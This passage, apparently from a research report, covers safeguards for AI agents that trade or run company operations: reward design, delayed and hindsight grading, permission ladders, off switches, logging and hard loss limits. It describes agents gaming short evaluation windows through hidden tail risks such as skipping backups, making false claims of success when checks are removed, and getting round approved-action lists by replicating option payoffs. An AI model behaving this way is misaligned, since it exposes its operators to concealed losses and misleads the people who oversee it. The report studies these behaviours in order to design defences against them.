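A direct test would be to train similar agents on different rewards, such as three-month returns, Sharpe ratios and ten-year returns, and then let them borrow and trade options. Researchers could then count how often each agent sold puts, increased its bets after losses or added leverage. Neither benchmark included this test. Their agents traded shares or funds and could not sell options.

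The closest evidence is mildly reassuring. In 54 further runs, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* gave three models different kinds of account, including one that allowed positions of up to twice the agent's capital. No model borrowed, and agents with that account invested only 47% of their capital on average. The agents in the main study tended to sell the shares that had fallen furthest below their highs rather than buy more of them. In the 2020 crash, they cut their shareholdings from 69% of capital at the market's peak to 14% at its low.

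However, these were general-purpose models that followed a prompt and had not been trained to maximise trading returns. Their caution is weak evidence of how an agent would behave after thousands of training episodes in which selling puts earned a high reward.

One possible safeguard is to subtract a penalty for downside deviation from the reward, as Srivastava and Aryan propose. Downside deviation is calculated like the standard deviation but counts only losses. In the running example, this safeguard would fail if the training data contained no crash. The monthly downside deviation would be 0.46% for the losing strategy and 0.55% for the sound one, so the losing strategy would receive the smaller penalty. With the true odds of a crash, the losing strategy's downside deviation would be about 6%.

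Chen and Cheng trained their hedging agent to reduce expected shortfall on 40-day stretches of real market history from 1996 to 2017, including crashes. Overall, the agent improved on delta hedging by 3.1%. Its expected shortfall was 8.9% lower in volatile, falling markets but 7% to 10% higher in rising markets. The agent had learned to favour protection against a fall, which is roughly the opposite of selling puts.

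So a short evaluation window could also make a firm reject a safer agent. A firm that had compared the two methods only in a rising market would have preferred delta hedging.

The agent didn't beat delta hedging when it trained in a simulator where prices moved randomly with constant volatility. Training in a simulator with changing volatility produced only part of the improvement.

### Agents that run operations

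Companies now sell agents that handle ordinary work for months at a time. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) describes Meta's Muse, which has its own email address and graded permissions, and other agents that keep a memory and work through long tasks. In these products, the user usually sets the permissions once. There is no regular review in which the agent gains authority for good work or loses it after failures.

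Su simulated a personal agent over 3,000 tasks, with a system that checked the agent's work and adjusted its resources and permissions. Removing the checks raised the value produced per unit of resources by 14%, because checking uses resources. But the share of false claims of success rose from 11.5% to 13.7%, and the net value after bonuses fell by 8.7%. A company that looked only at the first figure would stop checking. Su wrote the agent's behaviour into the simulation's equations, so the results show how a measure can mislead, but not how often real agents make false claims.

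A hypothetical example with backups shows how a short evaluation window could hide a tail risk. Suppose an agent runs a company's computers and is scored each month on how much money it saves. Keeping and testing backups costs $4,000 a month. In any month there is a 0.5% chance that the main system fails, and a failure without a working backup would cost the company $2 million.

Each month, skipping the backups saves $4,000 and adds an expected loss of $10,000. Yet the company has a 94% chance of having no failure in the first year, in which case it sees a saving of $48,000. The chance of no failure in three years is 83%. If the company tries several agents and keeps the cheapest, it will probably choose one that skips backups. An agent that keeps too little stock of a rarely needed spare part would look efficient for the same reason.

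### Delayed grading and grading in hindsight

Delaying an AI agent's evaluation is like deferring a manager's bonus. The delay reveals a risk only if the risk lasts. If the agent skips backups in January and makes a good one in February, the January risk is over, and waiting until December adds no information about it. Deferral likewise reveals little about a manager who has stopped selling short-dated puts.

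Grading in hindsight can work faster if the evaluator stages a failure instead of waiting for one. The company could switch off a copy of its system without warning and ask the agent to restore it, which an agent with no backup could not do. If drills happen in one month out of twelve on average, a penalty of more than $48,000 per failed drill outweighs the saving from skipping backups. If the company relied on real failures, a penalty of $800,000 would be enough in theory, but the agent would have a 61% chance of completing 100 months of training without receiving it.

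The main evidence for hindsight grading is RLHS, in which AI consultants were more useful when trained on feedback from evaluators who had seen simulated outcomes. The trading benchmark also shows that the timing of a grade can change the result. After five trading days, the shares that agents had sold were 0.32% ahead of the market and those they had bought were 0.18% ahead. After twenty days, both groups were about 1% ahead. An evaluator would have judged the choices poor after a week and neutral after a month. Both tests involve ordinary outcomes, so they don't show that hindsight grading prevents rare disasters.

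A grade that arrives a year late may also be for a version of the agent that is no longer in use. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that providers update the models they host, so the version a firm has checked may not be the one it is running.

### Retraining, withdrawal and liability

An employer can claw back a trader's bonus after a loss, but an AI agent has no money to return. Developers can instead retrain the agent so that similar choices score badly. Retraining can correct every copy of the agent at once, which is impossible with human traders, but it does not compensate anyone for the loss. If retraining changes how the agent trades, three good years beforehand are also poor evidence of what it will do afterwards.

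A firm can also withdraw an agent or reduce its permissions. In Su's design, an agent begins with permission only to read files. It can earn permission to draft documents, send messages and run programs, but it always needs approval to spend money or delete anything. After a serious mistake, it returns to a lower level of permission. In the simulation, using one fixed level of authority instead cut the value per unit of resources by 48%, mainly because the agent could no longer carry out complex tasks.

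The ladder limits the damage from an agent's early mistakes, but promotion depends on a clean record. The agent in the backup example would have a 94% chance of a clean first year, after which it could get more authority. Drills like the one described above would make the record more informative.

Withdrawal also requires a working off switch. According to a Wolters Kluwer survey cited in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 72% of American banks have no off switch for AI models or no procedure for reporting their failures. Even a good switch only prevents further losses, and in the running example most of the loss occurs in a single month.

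Liability is the safeguard most like clawback because it makes a person or company pay. Regulators have clarified some responsibilities. Ren and colleagues report that the European securities regulator, ESMA, holds investment firms fully responsible for the trading algorithms they use, even those supplied by another company. US bank regulators replaced their guidance on the risks of financial models in April 2026, but the new guidance doesn't cover agents based on generative AI.

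Regulators have acted against firms over simpler automation. In a 2021 action against Robinhood, FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, found that the firm had used "option account approval bots" with limited human oversight. This case and the European rule establish who is responsible, but they don't show that assigning responsibility makes agents safer.

Limited liability can also weaken developers' incentive to avoid large losses, as it does for managers. Suppose a small company earns $1 million a year by supplying an agent that runs the losing strategy with $100 million of customers' money. A crash costs the customers about $60 million, but the company has only $5 million. Its expected liability is about $0.6 million a year, so the business is still profitable. If it had to cover the whole loss, the expected cost would be nearly $7 million a year. Compulsory insurance could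 make the company bear that cost through its premiums, if the insurer examined the agent before setting the price.

### Incentives stated in a prompt

Developers could try the simplest version of a pay contract, which is to tell the agent that it will be rewarded. Su tested this on 60 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars or answering questions from documents. Half the runs used a neutral prompt, and the other half added the message "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success".

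With a small DeepSeek model, the success rate was 90% with the neutral prompt and 87% with the added message, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.62). In a second arrangement, Su sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with more reasoning time, and allowed one retry after a failure. The success rate was 100% with either prompt.

The experiment gives no support to the idea that a threat or a promised bonus in the prompt can replace a real safeguard. It also does not prove that such messages never matter. The models already solved every task in three of the four groups, so only the 15 scheduling tasks left room for improvement, and the experiment measured success, not willingness to take risks.

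Specific instructions have more effect. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, GPT-5.6 Luna received an instruction to keep 30% of its capital in cash when the market looked uncertain or dangerous. The share it invested fell in all six comparisons, by 30 percentage points on average, and its largest loss from a peak was 9 points smaller. Like other limits, holding cash can also reduce returns. A fixed rule to keep half the capital in cash improved returns by 24 points in the falling market of 2022 but reduced them by 25 points in 2020, when the market recovered.

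### Logs and simulated crashes

Inspecting an agent requires keeping the right records. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of evidence about a trading decision, including the information the agent received, the model version, the contents of the agent's memory and the broker's record of the trade. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

Researchers most often record the agent's own explanation, which is weak evidence because it can differ from what led to the trade. Independent broker records and repeat runs with identical information are much rarer. Even good logs can be hard to interpret. In one benchmark of failures involving several agents, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

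Firms that test agents in simulated crashes should be careful about replaying famous ones, because language models may have memorized what happened. GPT-5.6 Luna was given no data and ranked individual shares by how they had moved in 2022. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the true one, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. Showing it the real company names didn't improve its forecasts, so memorization may not have affected its trading, but using invented crashes avoids the problem.

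A test should also include many copies of the agent. Wang and Saxena measured how three language models reacted to falling prices, then put agents that made similar decisions into a simulated market. They began with a crash of 9.2%, about the size of the brief American "flash crash" of May 2010. Adding 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened the crash to 17.3%. A test of one agent would have missed this because its sales would barely have moved the price.

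### Hard limits

In the same simulation, automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the model removed the extra fall, including under 15 variations of the experiment. Real markets are more complicated, but the result suggests that a limit can work even when the model keeps making the same bad decision. Wang and Saxena also examined the published code of seven academic trading agents and found no such limits outside the model.

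A limit on the number of trades can miss the risk of a large loss. In the earlier example, the agent sells one put whether or not it buys a second one for protection, so a cap on the number of puts sold would allow both versions. A cap of $500 on the largest possible loss would allow the protected version, which can lose $400, and block the unprotected one, which can lose about $9,900. The broker should also check each part of the order, because the agent would be exposed if only the sale went through. It should add up the possible losses across the whole account too, since a hundred protected puts on the same index could lose $40,000 together. Only three of the 26 options systems had full safeguards for the whole portfolio.

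A firm can go further and limit the agent to approved actions. In Gencay's system, the agent builds strategies from components on a fixed list, and the software rejects anything else. The agents could still work within this restriction. When the software checked each step and returned the errors, 99 of 100 proposals from GPT-4.1 and 80 of 100 from Claude Sonnet 5 were valid.

Such a list protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of. An agent could still reproduce a put option's payoff by trading ordinary shares. To catch this, a firm has to run the agent through simulated market falls of different sizes, letting it keep trading as prices drop, and limit how much the whole account may lose.
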